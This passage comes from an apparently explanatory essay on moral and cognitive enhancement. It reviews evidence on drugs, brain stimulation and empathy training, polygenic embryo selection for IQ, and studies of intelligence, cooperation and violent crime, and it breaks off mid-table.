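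Loyalty can also make people less honest. *The Role of Oxytocin in Antisocial Personality Disorders*, a review, describes an experiment in which 60 men predicted coin tosses and reported their own scores, which earned money for their group. Those given oxytocin lied more, and more quickly. These men did nothing worse than win some money unfairly, but an army could have more use than a peace movement for a drug that makes people lie for their side and time their attacks better.

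### An effect of 0.24 on empathy

*Therapeutic modulation of empathy* (Niazi, 2026) reviews many ways of increasing empathy. It puts oxytocin's average effect at 0.24, which is small, with a plausible range from 0.02 to 0.46.

The figure comes from *A meta-analytic review of the relationship between empathy and oxytocin* (Stark, Bobadilla and colleagues, 2023), which combined 17 studies with 1,151 participants, mostly men and none of them patients. Niazi's table lists the result under affective empathy, which means sharing other people's feelings. But Stark and colleagues suspected that oxytocin might mainly affect cognitive empathy, the ability to work out what others feel. They were interested in psychopaths, who already understand other people's feelings fairly well but don't share them. Giving psychopaths a drug that improved only this understanding could be useless or even harmful.

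Gains in this ability can be small. In a well-known test of it, participants look at 36 photographs of eyes and choose the word that best describes each person's emotion. *Oxytocin—a social peptide?* reports that 30 people in an early experiment got about 27 right after oxytocin and 26 after a placebo.

Repeated doses of oxytocin have not worked better than single doses, at least in trials that aimed to help people with autism socially. Fang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Intranasal Oxytocin on Social Interaction*, combined 12 trials with 733 participants, who took oxytocin or a placebo for between four days and 12 weeks. The average effect was −0.05, not significantly different from zero. This is weak evidence about moral enhancement, because autism is not a lack of kindness, but it gives no reason to expect a modest effect of one dose to grow with regular use.

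### Serotonin and the price of pain

The psychologist Molly Crockett and her colleagues ran the experiment with the antidepressant citalopram that Harris and Chan discussed. In 2010 they compared the drug with atomoxetine and a placebo in a small group of healthy volunteers. Citalopram made people less willing to approve of killing one person to save five, but only when the harm was emotionally vivid.

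The volunteers also played the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. If someone offers you £2 out of £10, rejecting the offer costs you £2 but costs them £8. Volunteers on citalopram rejected fewer unfair offers, apparently because they were more reluctant to hurt the other player. The drug had its strongest effects on people who already had a lot of empathy.

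Being less willing to harm one person to save many is not clearly better or worse. An engineer at a failing dam might have to choose between opening a gate, which would flood a farmhouse with one person inside, and leaving it shut, which would let the water reach a village of 200. If she can't bring herself to open the gate, everyone in the village may die. But the same reluctance might stop a terrorist who believes that killing thousands now will save millions later.

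People can also give the same answer to a dilemma for different reasons. Someone may approve of killing one person to save five others because he cares about the five, or because he doesn't much mind killing. In 2011 the psychologists Daniel Bartels and David Pizarro found that students who approved of more of these killings tended to score higher on psychopathic traits. A drug that changes people's answers may therefore have changed their compassion, their reasoning or only their squeamishness.

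Crockett and her colleagues avoided part of this problem in a 2015 experiment by measuring how much money people would give up to prevent pain. They gave 175 healthy volunteers citalopram, levodopa (a Parkinson's drug that raises dopamine) or a placebo. The volunteers then chose between more money with more electric shocks and less money with fewer. The shocks were sometimes for themselves and sometimes for a stranger.

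| | Paid to prevent one shock to oneself | Paid to prevent one shock to a stranger | Stranger's price compared with one's own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 35p | 44p | 26% higher |
| Citalopram | 60p | 73p | 22% higher |

On placebo, people gave up more money to spare a stranger from shocks than to spare themselves. Citalopram raised both amounts by about two thirds, so it seems to have made people care more about all pain without making them less selfish. Levodopa removed the extra concern for strangers. Because the money and shocks were real, the experiment is better evidence of how people behave than answers to imaginary dilemmas.

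A single dose of citalopram made people more protective of strangers, but months of treatment may have a different effect. Niazi cites a study in which patients with depression showed less empathy for other people's pain, and less activity in the related brain regions, after three months on antidepressants. The study had no placebo group, so something other than the drug might explain part of the change. Between 40% and 60% of people who take this type of antidepressant report feeling emotionally detached.

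### Propranolol and racial bias

One of the few direct tests of whether a pill can weaken a counter-moral emotion used propranolol, a common heart drug. Propranolol blocks some of the effects of adrenaline and noradrenaline, and doctors also prescribe it for anxiety. In 2012 the psychologist Sylvia Terbeck and her colleagues, including Kahane and Savulescu, gave 36 white volunteers either 40 mg of propranolol or a placebo. They then used the Implicit Association Test to compare how quickly the volunteers associated black and white people with pleasant and unpleasant words.

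The placebo group associated white people more readily with pleasant words, but the propranolol group showed no such bias. The drug had no effect on the racial attitudes that volunteers expressed when asked.

This is some evidence against Harris's view that drugs can't affect racial aversion, but it doesn't address his point that racist behaviour is the main problem, because the researchers measured split-second differences in how fast people pressed keys, not whether anyone treated black people better. With only about 18 people in each group, the experiment needs a much larger replication. A drug that calms people generally might also weaken useful reactions, such as alarm at seeing someone else in danger.

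### MDMA and psychedelics

MDMA, the drug known as ecstasy, has much more noticeable effects. It makes the brain release large amounts of serotonin, and people who take it often feel open and close to others. In 2014 the pharmacologist Cédric Hysek and colleagues gave it to 32 healthy volunteers, who felt more empathy when they looked at pictures of people in emotional situations. The men also divided money more generously. But the drug made volunteers worse at recognising fearful, angry and sad faces, expressions that may show someone needs help or is dangerous.

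Niazi's table of effects on empathy lists an effect of 0.91 for therapy with MDMA, far larger than oxytocin's, but this figure measures improvement in the symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder, not empathy. In two large trials, 67% to 71% of patients who had therapy with MDMA no longer met the criteria for the disorder, compared with 32% to 47% of those who had therapy with a placebo. The FDA declined to approve the treatment in August 2024. One of its concerns was that patients could tell whether they had taken the drug, so their expectations might explain part of the benefit. Recovery from trauma can make someone easier to live with, but the trials were not designed to test whether it makes them kinder or more honest.

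Psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms, comes closer to a lasting effect. Niazi describes a placebo-controlled trial in which patients with major depression shared other people's feelings, especially pleasant ones, more strongly for several weeks after taking it. Their ability to work out what others felt hardly changed. The trial was fairly small. Depression can also cut people off from others, so some patients may have improved because they became less depressed. Healthy people would have less room to improve.

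Some philosophers hope that psychedelics could do more than raise or lower a single emotion. *Psychedelics as moral bioenhancers* (Streicher, Register and colleagues, 2025) describes the view of Brian Earp, a co-author, that they might help people break rigid habits of thought and respond more flexibly to moral problems. Some societies have long used them in this way, usually together with spiritual practices. If the benefits depend on those practices, a pill alone may not produce them. The paper also reports concerns that psychedelics make people more suggestible and so more vulnerable to unscrupulous therapists and charismatic leaders. A cult could exploit this suggestibility to recruit members, which matters for humanity's safety because groups such as Aum Shinrikyo have tried to obtain weapons of mass destruction.

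### Stimulating the moral brain

Researchers can use magnetic pulses and weak currents to alter activity in parts of the brain near the surface. Darby and Pascual-Leone (2017), in *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation*, found 48 studies of stimulation and morally relevant behaviour. Many report results that sound like moral enhancement. In one, a current over the middle of the prefrontal cortex reduced racial bias on the Implicit Association Test by almost one standard deviation. In another, stimulation of the right side made men less aggressive, with an effect size of 1.5.

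Other results are less reassuring. One team stimulated the right prefrontal cortex while people played the ultimatum game, in which the other player can punish them by rejecting their offer, and the dictator game, in which he must accept whatever he gets. A current meant to increase activity there made people offer about a third more in the ultimatum game but give less in the dictator game. They seem to have become better at adjusting to the threat of punishment, which is useful in a society with good laws but doesn't help when someone can do harm secretly.

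A current meant to reduce activity in the same general area made people better at lying and feel less guilty about it. Magnetic pulses over a region behind the right ear made people judge failed attempts to harm someone as more permissible. After such pulses, people might be more lenient towards someone who tries to poison another person but uses sugar by mistake, although he is as dangerous as a poisoner who succeeds.

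Researchers also can't reliably predict the direction of an effect. Stimulating the prefrontal cortex has made people more willing to sacrifice one person for several in some experiments and less willing in others. For one of these experiments, Darby and Pascual-Leone report opposite results in their table and text. They conclude that morality depends on several interacting abilities, so a change that improves behaviour in one situation may make it worse in another.

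The largest reported effects probably exaggerate what stimulation can do, because small studies with striking results are more likely to be published. According to Niazi, a meta-analysis of 22 studies of magnetic stimulation found an average effect size for empathy of only 0.18 to 0.20. The changes usually last between a few minutes and an hour, which is long enough for a laboratory game but too short for most other uses.

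### Mindfulness and compassion training

People can also practise empathy. Mindfulness courses teach them to observe their thoughts and feelings calmly, and compassion exercises ask them to wish others well, starting with friends and moving on to strangers or even enemies. The table compares the average effects of such training with those of oxytocin and brain stimulation. The figures for oxytocin come from Stark and colleagues, and the rest come from Niazi.

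| Intervention | Average effect on empathy (*d*) | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Oxytocin | 0.24 | No reliable lasting effect |
| Magnetic stimulation | 0.18 to 0.20 | Minutes to an hour |
| Weak electric currents | 0.18 to 0.25 | Minutes to an hour |
| Mindfulness training | 0.37 | Depends on continued practice |
| Virtual reality | 0.51 for sharing feelings, uncertain for understanding them | Fades after the session |
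| Training for health workers | 0.58 | Often declines without refreshers |

Training appears to work better than the drugs, but the comparison is biased in its favour. People on a compassion course know they are taking one, and after weeks of it they will probably know which answers on a questionnaire count as empathetic. Niazi also describes the figure for mindfulness inconsistently, once as an average for all courses and once as the effect of courses longer than 24 hours.

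Some evidence doesn't rely on self-reports. When health students practised with simulated patients, observers saw a larger improvement (1.27) than the students reported (0.46). The observers may have partly rewarded rehearsed phrases, but patients can benefit from those too. Schools can reach far more people than clinics. A meta-analysis of 424 studies, with more than 575,000 pupils in 53 countries, found that lessons in social and emotional skills improved behaviour as well as attitudes.

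Training is therefore a stronger candidate than drugs at present. It is also safer, and people can stop whenever they like. This supports Harris's preference for education, at least until someone finds a drug with larger and more lasting effects.

Even a lasting increase in empathy might do little to prevent violence. *The (non)relation between empathy and aggression* (2014), a meta-analysis of studies of adults, found a correlation of only −0.11 between empathy and aggression. If that correlation arose entirely because low empathy causes aggression, raising empathy by 0.37 standard deviations would reduce aggression by about 0.04 standard deviations (0.37 × 0.11), which would be almost impossible to notice in an individual.

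### Years, hostile people and high stakes

Most drug and stimulation experiments end within hours, and the longest trial that Fang and colleagues included followed people for only three weeks after the last dose. Over several years, a trusting person may become less trusting after several betrayals, or fall under the influence of someone who exploits her, and an experiment in which strangers meet once cannot detect such changes.

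The volunteers are also unrepresentative of the people who worry Persson and Savulescu. Most are healthy students. Citalopram had less effect on people with little empathy, and *How factors of the therapeutic alliance interact with oxytocin neurotransmission in psychotherapy* (Eckert and Schandro, 2025) cites a study in which oxytocin made people with borderline personality disorder less trusting. The review of oxytocin and antisocial personality disorder found only two studies of people who had the disorder, with conflicting results on whether the hormone reduced aggression.

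Raising the stakes is harder, since no ethics committee would let volunteers choose whether to injure someone seriously. Researchers could instead record what people do outside the laboratory, but serious violence is so rare that they would need enormous trials. Suppose one person in 1,000 commits a serious assault each year and a drug halves that rate. A one-year trial would need about 47,000 people on the drug and 47,000 on placebo to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A trial to detect an effect on mass murder would have to be far larger, because people who plan it are much rarer.

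## Genetic prediction and what selecting embryos could achieve

Embryo selection attracts people who want lasting gains in intelligence, because genes last a lifetime while the effects of a drug wear off. It can do nothing for anyone already born. In 2021 the American company Genomic Prediction announced the first baby whose parents had chosen it by polygenic score, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*. City News Service's *Super babies?* reports that there were probably hundreds of such children by 2025.

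### How parents choose an embryo

Embryo selection adds a step to in vitro fertilisation (IVF):

1. The woman takes hormones so that several eggs ripen at once. A doctor collects the eggs, and a laboratory fertilises them.
2. After about five days, the laboratory removes a few cells from each surviving embryo and freezes the embryos.
3. The laboratory reads the DNA in these cells, and a company calculates a polygenic score for each embryo.
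4. The parents pick an embryo, and a doctor transfers it to the womb. If no birth follows, they try another.

Each egg and sperm carries a random half of a parent's genes, so a couple's embryos differ from one another as siblings do.

### The expected gain

The average gain, compared with picking an embryo at random, is the product of three numbers:

$$G = k_n \times r \times s$$

The first, $k_n$, is the average number of standard deviations by which the highest of $n$ scores exceeds the mean. It is 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten. The second, $r$, is the correlation between the score and IQ among siblings. The third, $s$, is the standard deviation of IQ among siblings. Siblings' IQs correlate at about 0.5, so the variance within a family is half that of the population. This makes $s$ equal to 15 × √0.5, or about 10.6 points.

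Nucleus Genomics reports that its score explains about 19% of the variance in cognitive ability between siblings. The share of variance explained is the square of the correlation, so $r$ is √0.19, or about 0.44. With ten embryos, the expected gain is 1.54 × 0.44 × 10.6, or about 7 IQ points, compared with about 16 for a perfect predictor.

Kian Sadeghi, the founder of Nucleus, advertised a larger number. When he announced a new set of models called Vitruvian in September 2026, he wrote that it could "optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points". According to Freedom Bunker, the company's white paper gives 14.3 points as the expected gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of ten embryos, and half that, about 7 points, as the gain from choosing the top embryo instead of an average one. The gap is twice the gain because the lowest score is about as far below the average as the highest is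 above it. The smaller figure is the expected benefit of the test, because parents who skip it get an average embryo on average, not the lowest-scoring one.

The gain also shrinks when transfers fail. Parents usually start with their favourite embryo and work down the list until they have a child. *Embryo selection*, an online cost-benefit analysis, models the process this way. The last column of the table assumes, for illustration, that each transfer has a 50% chance of leading to a birth.

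| Embryos | Top score (standard deviations above average) | Expected gain in IQ points | Gap between best and worst | Gain if half of transfers fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.6 | 5.2 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 5.4 | 10.8 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.1 | 14.2 | 5.2 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 8.6 | 17.3 | 7.0 |

Increasing the number of embryos from ten to twenty adds only about 1.5 points, because extreme scores are rare. Many couples have far fewer than ten, and those with a single usable embryo cannot select at all.

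These are averages, and any particular child may turn out very differently. On the same assumptions, the higher-scoring of two embryos would grow up to have the higher IQ about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if the parents picked at random. Even if parents chose the highest-scoring of ten embryos, there would be about a one in four chance that the child's IQ would be lower than the average for their children without selection.

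### How good the predictions are

Nucleus's estimate is much higher than earlier ones. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani et al., 2019, *Cell*) put the average gain at about 2.5 IQ points with five embryos and about 3 with ten. Under the formula, a gain of 2.5 points corresponds to a score that explains only about 4% of the variance between siblings. The gain grows with the square root of the variance explained, so explaining nearly five times as much variance only roughly doubles the gain.

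The new model combines roughly seven million variants, using genetic data from about 500,000 people. Nucleus tested it on about 40,000 siblings in the UK Biobank, a large British health database. Testing on siblings is a strength because they grow up in the same home with the same family income, so differences between their scores can't simply reflect richer or poorer childhoods. Scores that predict years of schooling in unrelated people are easier to misread. An article from UC Davis reports that the latest one explains about 15% of the differences in schooling among unrelated white Americans. Merchant, a researcher quoted in the article, attributes part of the score's success to childhood circumstances rather than intelligence.

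The tests of Nucleus's model also have weaknesses. Nucleus's measure of IQ is the Biobank's brief test of verbal and numerical reasoning, and the 19% includes an upward correction for that test's unreliability. This correction is reasonable if the test measures general ability plus random error, but it may account for part of the apparent progress since 2019. Nucleus, which sells the model, also built and tested it.

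Other estimates are similar, however. Herasight's researchers put the correlation for their own score at about 0.45 after a similar correction, which would give a gain of 7.4 points with ten embryos. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, by The Infinitesimal, a critic of the industry, simulated 100,000 families who each chose the best of ten embryos and found a gain of about 6 points. It also noted that one person's score changes by an average of 8 points when they retake an IQ test a month later. A couple may therefore not notice the difference in their own child, but across a million children the random testing errors would cancel out and the 6-point gain would remain.

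The companies and this critic therefore disagree more about whether the average gain is worth having than about its size. Better scores could also add only a little to that gain. Nucleus says its score already captures about 62% of the effect of common genetic variants on cognitive ability. Capturing all of it would raise the gain from selecting among ten embryos to about 9 points (7.1 / √0.62), which is also the ceiling that *Embryo selection* calculated from different data. Rare variants could raise it somewhat further, but they are harder to study because few people carry each one.

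All of these figures come from statistical models. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* notes that nobody has followed up children born after this kind of selection, and it will be years before they are old enough for a convincing comparison.

### The advertising ruling and the doctors' verdict

Nucleus advertised in the New York subway with the slogans "Have your best baby" and "IQ is 50% genetic". The second slogan refers to heritability, the share of the differences between people in a population that is associated with genetic differences. It doesn't mean that a company can predict half of those differences. Nucleus's scores explain 19% of the variance between siblings for IQ, 43% for height and 18% for body mass index, according to MeteoWeb's *Selezione genetica degli embrioni per quoziente intellettivo* (2026).

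On 11 September 2026, the National Advertising Division, the American advertising industry's watchdog, recommended that Nucleus change or drop several claims. The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026) reports that the company had overstated the accuracy of its predictions, including those for disease risk, height, IQ and eye colour. Freedom Bunker reports that the watchdog found Nucleus had not shown it could tell which embryo in a batch would grow up to have the highest IQ. Nucleus rejected the findings and said it would appeal.

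The ruling came a week before Sadeghi announced Vitruvian, but the new model's figures support it. A score that ranks two siblings correctly 64% of the time cannot reliably pick out the cleverest of ten. The ruling is also compatible with an average gain of several points, because selecting with a weak predictor can raise the average even though the predictor is unreliable in any single case. An opinion piece in Live Science (2026) argues that the industry has no agreed standard of accuracy and faces few penalties for misleading advertisements.

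Doctors' organisations object to the screening itself as well as the advertising. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM), the leading professional body for American fertility doctors, published its position in December 2025. ASRM's *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2026) concludes that clinics should not offer polygenic screening for now, even against disease, and that researchers should study it only under an ethics board's supervision. It also rejects selecting for traits such as intelligence, which it considers beyond the scope of reproductive medicine. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) had already concluded in 2024 that "the practice has moved too fast with too little evidence".

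Several of ASRM's objections also apply to IQ, although ASRM declines to discuss intelligence and so its statement doesn't show that the companies' IQ figures are wrong. Most of the data come from adults who grew up decades ago, so the scores may fit today's newborns less well. A couple who want a top-scoring embryo may go through extra rounds of IVF, with its medical risks, and that embryo may still fail to implant. Parents may also treat children according to their scores, encouraging one and holding another back. If they transfer the highest-scoring embryo first, the younger children may grow up as the second choice.

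ASRM also shows how large relative reductions in risk can mislead patients. By one estimate, selection could lower the risk of type 1 diabetes by 35%. Only 0.34% of Americans have the disease, so the risk would fall by 0.12 percentage points, or about one case avoided for every 830 children.

### Side effects and ancestry

Many genetic variants affect several traits, which geneticists call pleiotropy. Eurasia Review's *Report Sounds Alarm On Efficacy, Safety, Ethics Of Embryo Selection*, a summary of a special report in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, explains that parents who select for one trait may unintentionally change others. If a variant slightly raised both intelligence and the risk of a mental illness, selecting the embryo with the highest intelligence score would also raise that risk.

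Herasight's researchers found no substantial harm of this kind. People with higher scores tended to have less heart and metabolic disease than their siblings. This is somewhat reassuring about a gain of a few points, but the researchers have a commercial interest in the score. Health records also can't rule out effects on unmeasured traits such as ruthlessness, which would matter a great deal to the people around the child.

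The scores also work less well for people whose ancestors came from outside Europe, because most people in the genetic databases have European ancestry. A variant in the score often has no effect itself but sits near one that does, and people from different parts of the world inherit different combinations of neighbouring variants. Herasight's *Building Better Scores For Embryo Screening* reports that accuracy falls roughly in proportion to genetic distance from the group used to train the score. In African Americans, Herasight's intelligence score kept about 66% of its effect. A gain of 7.4 points with ten embryos would therefore shrink to just under 5, while the price would stay the same.

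### Cost and unequal access

The $10,000 that one customer paid Nucleus covered only the screening. City News Service puts a full cycle of sequencing, scoring and selection at $50,000 to $200,000, which insurance doesn't cover. It describes the customers as mostly technology executives, investors and entrepreneurs. The laboratory work could become much cheaper, since *Embryo selection* estimated in 2016 that testing ten embryos would add about $3,500 to the cost of IVF. But couples who can conceive naturally would still have to pay for and go through IVF.

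If every couple in the world chose the embryo with the highest predicted intelligence out of ten, and no transfer failed, the share of people with an IQ above 145 would rise from about one in 740 to about one in 220. This would more than triple the number of such people among both potential attackers and defenders. But for a long time only a small minority will use the technology, so the average intelligence of humanity will hardly change.

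Selection by a small minority of couples could still noticeably increase the number of people with very high scores if those couples' children would tend to score highly anyway. Among couples whose children would average 120, about one child in 109 would exceed 145 without selection, compared with about one in 28 if each couple used the best of ten embryos. For couples whose children would average 100, such scores would be very rare with or without selection. If wealthier parents have more access to selection and also tend to have higher-scoring children, selection would add to their families' existing advantages.

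This could affect safety through power as well as ability. A small group of families that was richer, better connected and somewhat cleverer in each generation might find it easier to control companies and governments. A gain of 5 or 7 points would be a modest advantage compared with inherited money. Much larger gains could matter more, particularly if a few people got them decades before everyone else.

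### What strong enhancement would require

Selecting once from a normal batch of embryos cannot produce strong enhancement. With Nucleus's score, each standard deviation corresponds to about 4.6 IQ points, so a gain of 30 points would require an embryo 6.5 standard deviations above average. A couple would need more than ten billion embryos to expect one that high.

In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom calculated what selection could achieve if scientists knew the effect of every relevant variant. They assumed that genetic differences among a couple's embryos produce a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points. The last column applies Nucleus's weaker score to the same batches.

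| Method | Gain with perfect genetic prediction | Gain with Nucleus's score |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 10 | 11.5 points | 7 points |
| Best of 100 | 18.8 points | 12 points |
| Best of 1,000 | 24.3 points | 15 points |
| Best of 10, repeated for 5 generations | up to 65 points | at most about 35 points |

Even the best of 1,000 embryos would fall short of strong enhancement. Repeated selection is more powerful because it combines favourable variants from several embryos. Shulman and Bostrom describe a procedure, now usually called iterated embryo selection, that would compress many generations of selection into a few years. A laboratory would choose the highest-scoring embryos, take stem cells from them and turn these cells into eggs and sperm. It would then fertilise the eggs with the sperm, select among the resulting embryos and repeat the cycle, with only the final embryo becoming a child.

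The missing step is making usable human eggs and sperm from other cells. Scientists have done this in mice and produced healthy offspring. ASRM still classes the technique as experimental in humans. Conception, a startup backed by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, is trying to turn blood cells into eggs. If it succeeds, couples could have hundreds of embryos to choose from even without repeated selection.

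Repeated selection using the cells of only one couple would also require crossing siblings with each other, and inbreeding makes inherited diseases more likely. A laboratory could start with four couples instead, but after three rounds each of the eight founders would contribute only about an eighth of the child's genes, as much as a great-grandparent. Many prospective parents want a child more closely related to them than that.

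The score would also become less reliable with each round. It relies partly on variants that only sit near the ones that affect the trait, and every new generation of eggs and sperm separates some of these pairs. Side effects would accumulate, so a drawback too small to notice after one round might be serious after five. The child would also have a combination of genes unlike that of anyone in the data researchers used to build the score, and laboratory cells pick up mutations as they divide. The table's figure of 35 points is optimistic because it assumes that the fifth round works as well as the first.

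Gene editing could in principle avoid the need for generations of embryos by changing the relevant variants directly, but each variant has a tiny effect. If an average edit added 0.2 IQ points, a gain of 30 points would take 150 successful edits, or 300 if half of the chosen variants were only near the ones that affect IQ. Every edit also carries some risk of cutting the DNA in the wrong place.

Companies that want to edit embryos, such as Origin Genomics and Preventive, have not shown they can do anything on this scale. In SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*, Herasight's Jonathan Anomaly says that editing many genes at once "may be quite a few years away". Herasight sells the rival method, embryo selection, but his estimate is hard to dispute because scientists have not yet shown that even a single edit is safe enough for making a baby.

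### Selecting for character

Parents could also use these methods to select for moral traits. In *Enhancing Genetic Virtue* (2009), Mark Walker proposed a Genetic Virtue Project, in which philosophers, psychologists and geneticists would look for genetic variants associated with virtues such as truthfulness and caring. Parents could then use the results when choosing or altering embryos. Walker argues that virtues are personality traits and that personality is partly heritable. He thinks that if some of the evil in the world comes from human nature, people ought to try to change that nature.

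One objection is that virtue requires more than temperament. An agreeable child may grow up to be kind, but she may also obey a cruel boss because she dislikes conflict. Honesty and justice also require judgement about when to speak and what people deserve, and children mostly have to learn that judgement. Walker can reply that temperament makes some of these lessons easier, and that parents who try to raise a caring child already want the same outcome. However, Sparrow's contrast between teaching and drugs also applies here, because a child cannot argue with a choice her parents made before she was born.

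David Althaus and Tobias Baumann have a narrower goal that depends less on agreement about virtue. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020), they argue that people with strong psychopathic, sadistic, narcissistic and manipulative traits, such as Hitler, Stalin and Mao, are especially dangerous when they gain power. Among other measures, they suggest research on the genetics of these traits, so that parents who already use embryo selection could screen against them.

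Even a weak score could noticeably reduce the number of extreme cases. Suppose choosing the best of ten embryos lowered malevolence by 0.2 standard deviations, which would require a score that explained about 2% of the variance between siblings. The share of these children who were as malevolent as today's top 1% would fall to about one in 170, a drop of roughly 40%. But if only 1% of parents took part, the total number of such people would fall by only 0.4%, and malevolent parents would probably be among the least willing to screen for the trait.

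Selecting embryos for character as well as intelligence would reduce the gain in intelligence. If parents gave equal weight to two unrelated scores, each trait would get about 71% of the gain it would have had alone, so the IQ gain from ten embryos would fall from about 7 points to 5. That is a small loss for a society worried about clever but malicious people, but a couple would be giving up part of their own child's advantage mainly to protect strangers. Some parents might even want their child to be a little ruthless, to help the child compete for jobs.

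Building a good score would also be difficult. Geneticists need data on hundreds of thousands of people, and usually collect it with questionnaires. Manipulative people have an incentive to present themselves as kind, so the score might partly predict who admits to bad behaviour. Some of the relevant variants may also have good effects. Fearlessness, for example, is common among psychopaths but useful to firefighters and to people who stand up to a dictator.

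A government that controlled fertility clinics could instead use a reliable score to select for obedient citizens or ruthless soldiers. The results would take about two decades, which makes this less attractive to a dictator than propaganda or a secret police. A regime that expected to last for generations might be willing to wait.

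## Comparisons of more and less intelligent people and groups

Nobody has ever enhanced a whole population, so researchers instead compare people and groups who already differ in intelligence. Some of these comparisons cover more than a million people, and some record real behaviour, such as crimes and donations, which the drug trials did not. But people who differ in intelligence usually also differ in upbringing, income and temperament, any of which could explain why they behave differently.

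### Cooperation among people of similar ability

The usual laboratory test of cooperation is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The table shows the payoffs that Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) used in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
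| You cooperate | 48 for each | 12 for you, 50 for your partner |
| You defect | 50 for you, 12 for your partner | 25 for each |

Defecting always earns more in a single round, but in a repeated game a partner can punish it later. In the main version of the experiment, each round had a 75% chance of leading to another with the same partner, so a game lasted four rounds on average. Suppose your partner cooperates until you defect and then defects for the rest of the game. If you always cooperate, you can expect to earn 4 × 48, or 192. If you always defect, you can expect to earn 50 in the first round and 25 in each of an average of three later rounds, or 125.

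The players were students at the University of Warwick. They first took a reasoning test that involved completing visual patterns, and returned two days later to play against people with similar scores. They didn't know how the researchers had grouped them. In the first five games, the high-scoring and low-scoring groups cooperated about equally often. Cooperation then rose to between 80% and 90% in the high-scoring groups but stayed at about 40% in the low-scoring groups.

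The high scorers don't seem to have been kinder. High- and low-scoring groups gave similar answers when Proto and colleagues asked whether they cooperated because it was right or because it felt nice. The low scorers differed in that they more often defected just after both players had cooperated, which gained them 2 units but lost them much more later. In a different game, where breaking an agreement brought no immediate gain, the groups kept their agreements equally well.

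When the chance of another round was only 50%, cooperation was low in both kinds of group, apart from one high-scoring session. Cooperating can still be worthwhile in these shorter games, but it is riskier. With the payoffs above, starting with cooperation is worthwhile in the longer game if at least 16% of partners will keep cooperating in return, compared with 38% in the shorter game. The high scorers apparently cooperated when they were likely to gain from it.

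Proto and colleagues also grouped people by agreeableness and conscientiousness. Both traits affected cooperation, but only temporarily. This is some evidence against the idea that making people nicer would make the world more cooperative, although 45 minutes of a laboratory game is a short time to judge the effects of a character trait.

Jones (2008), in *Are smarter groups more cooperative?*, found a similar pattern when he combined repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments run at different universities from 1959 to 2003. Students cooperated 5% to 8% more often for every 100-point increase in their university's average score on the SAT, the American admissions test. Universities with high SAT scores also tend to have richer students, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment that sorts students from a single university.

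The Warwick experiment suggests that if only some people became smarter, their neighbours might benefit too. When high and low scorers played in the same session, cooperation rose among both, and groups of only high scorers did not do significantly better than these mixed groups. Low scorers earned about 3.5 units a round less when they played only among themselves.

### Cooperation with outsiders

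That benefit may depend on people not knowing who is smarter. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, 2023), 100 people in Germany played the same prisoner's dilemma. Some could see their own reasoning score and their partner's approximate score. Players who knew their partner had scored lower were about 12 percentage points less likely to begin by cooperating, and the effect grew with the gap between the scores. The lower scorers didn't clearly change their behaviour, so they lost money.

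In a second game, the players did best by agreeing on one of two outcomes, each favouring a different player. Higher scorers who knew they had scored higher pushed harder for the outcome they preferred, but they stopped doing so when the outcomes became more unequal. Enhanced people would often know who was enhanced, and many of the gaps would be larger than those between the German students. Enhanced people might therefore conclude that agreements with everyone else weren't worth making.

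Cooperation within a group can also harm people outside it. Two companies that secretly fix prices have solved a prisoner's dilemma, but their customers pay more as a result. Armies need cooperation as much as hospitals do. The Warwick players cooperated because their partners could punish them if they didn't, and people don't have that reason to cooperate with those who are too weak to retaliate or haven't been born yet.

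What people do for strangers who can't repay them is better evidence of goodwill. Elinder and Erixson (2025), in *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior*, linked the test scores of 1.2 million Swedes, nearly all of them men who had enlisted for compulsory military service, to official records of their later lives. According to Uppsala University's *Intelligence Linked to Behaviors That Benefit Society* (2025), each additional 15 IQ points was associated with a 40% higher likelihood of giving to charity, a 31% higher likelihood of voting and a 14% higher likelihood of owning an environmentally friendly car.

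Clever people may also be more likely to have had parents who gave to charity, so Elinder and Erixson compared twins. In the 2023 version of their paper, the twin with the higher score was still more likely to do each of the three, but the differences per 15 points shrank to 26%, 11% and 13%. Income and education explained little of the remaining differences. However, the study did not separate identical from fraternal twins, and fraternal twins differ in many genes, some of which may affect both intelligence and generosity.

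The results for charity are fairly encouraging, because donors mostly help people they will never meet. Voting and car ownership are less convincing signs of goodwill, since people also vote for their own interests and buy cars to impress others. In laboratory games where researchers give people money and ask them to share it, some studies find that more intelligent people give more, some that they give less, and others find no difference.

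### Violent crime

People with lower intelligence test scores are convicted of violent crimes more often. Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012), in *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by Family-Level Confounders?*, followed 700,514 men born in Sweden between 1961 and 1975. The army had tested them at about 18 on a scale from 1 to 9, where 5 is average and each point equals about 7.5 IQ points. In the sample of brothers that the researchers studied most closely, men with at least one violent conviction averaged 3.8, compared with 5.2 for men with none. Convictions were rarer at each higher score.

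Poor or chaotic homes might both lower boys' scores and make them violent. To allow for this, Frisell and colleagues compared brothers who grew up together. The link between ability and violence fell by almost half, from a coefficient of −0.19 per point to −0.10. Among full brothers, 6.6% of whom had a violent conviction, these coefficients imply roughly the following:

| | Chance of a violent conviction |
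|---|---|
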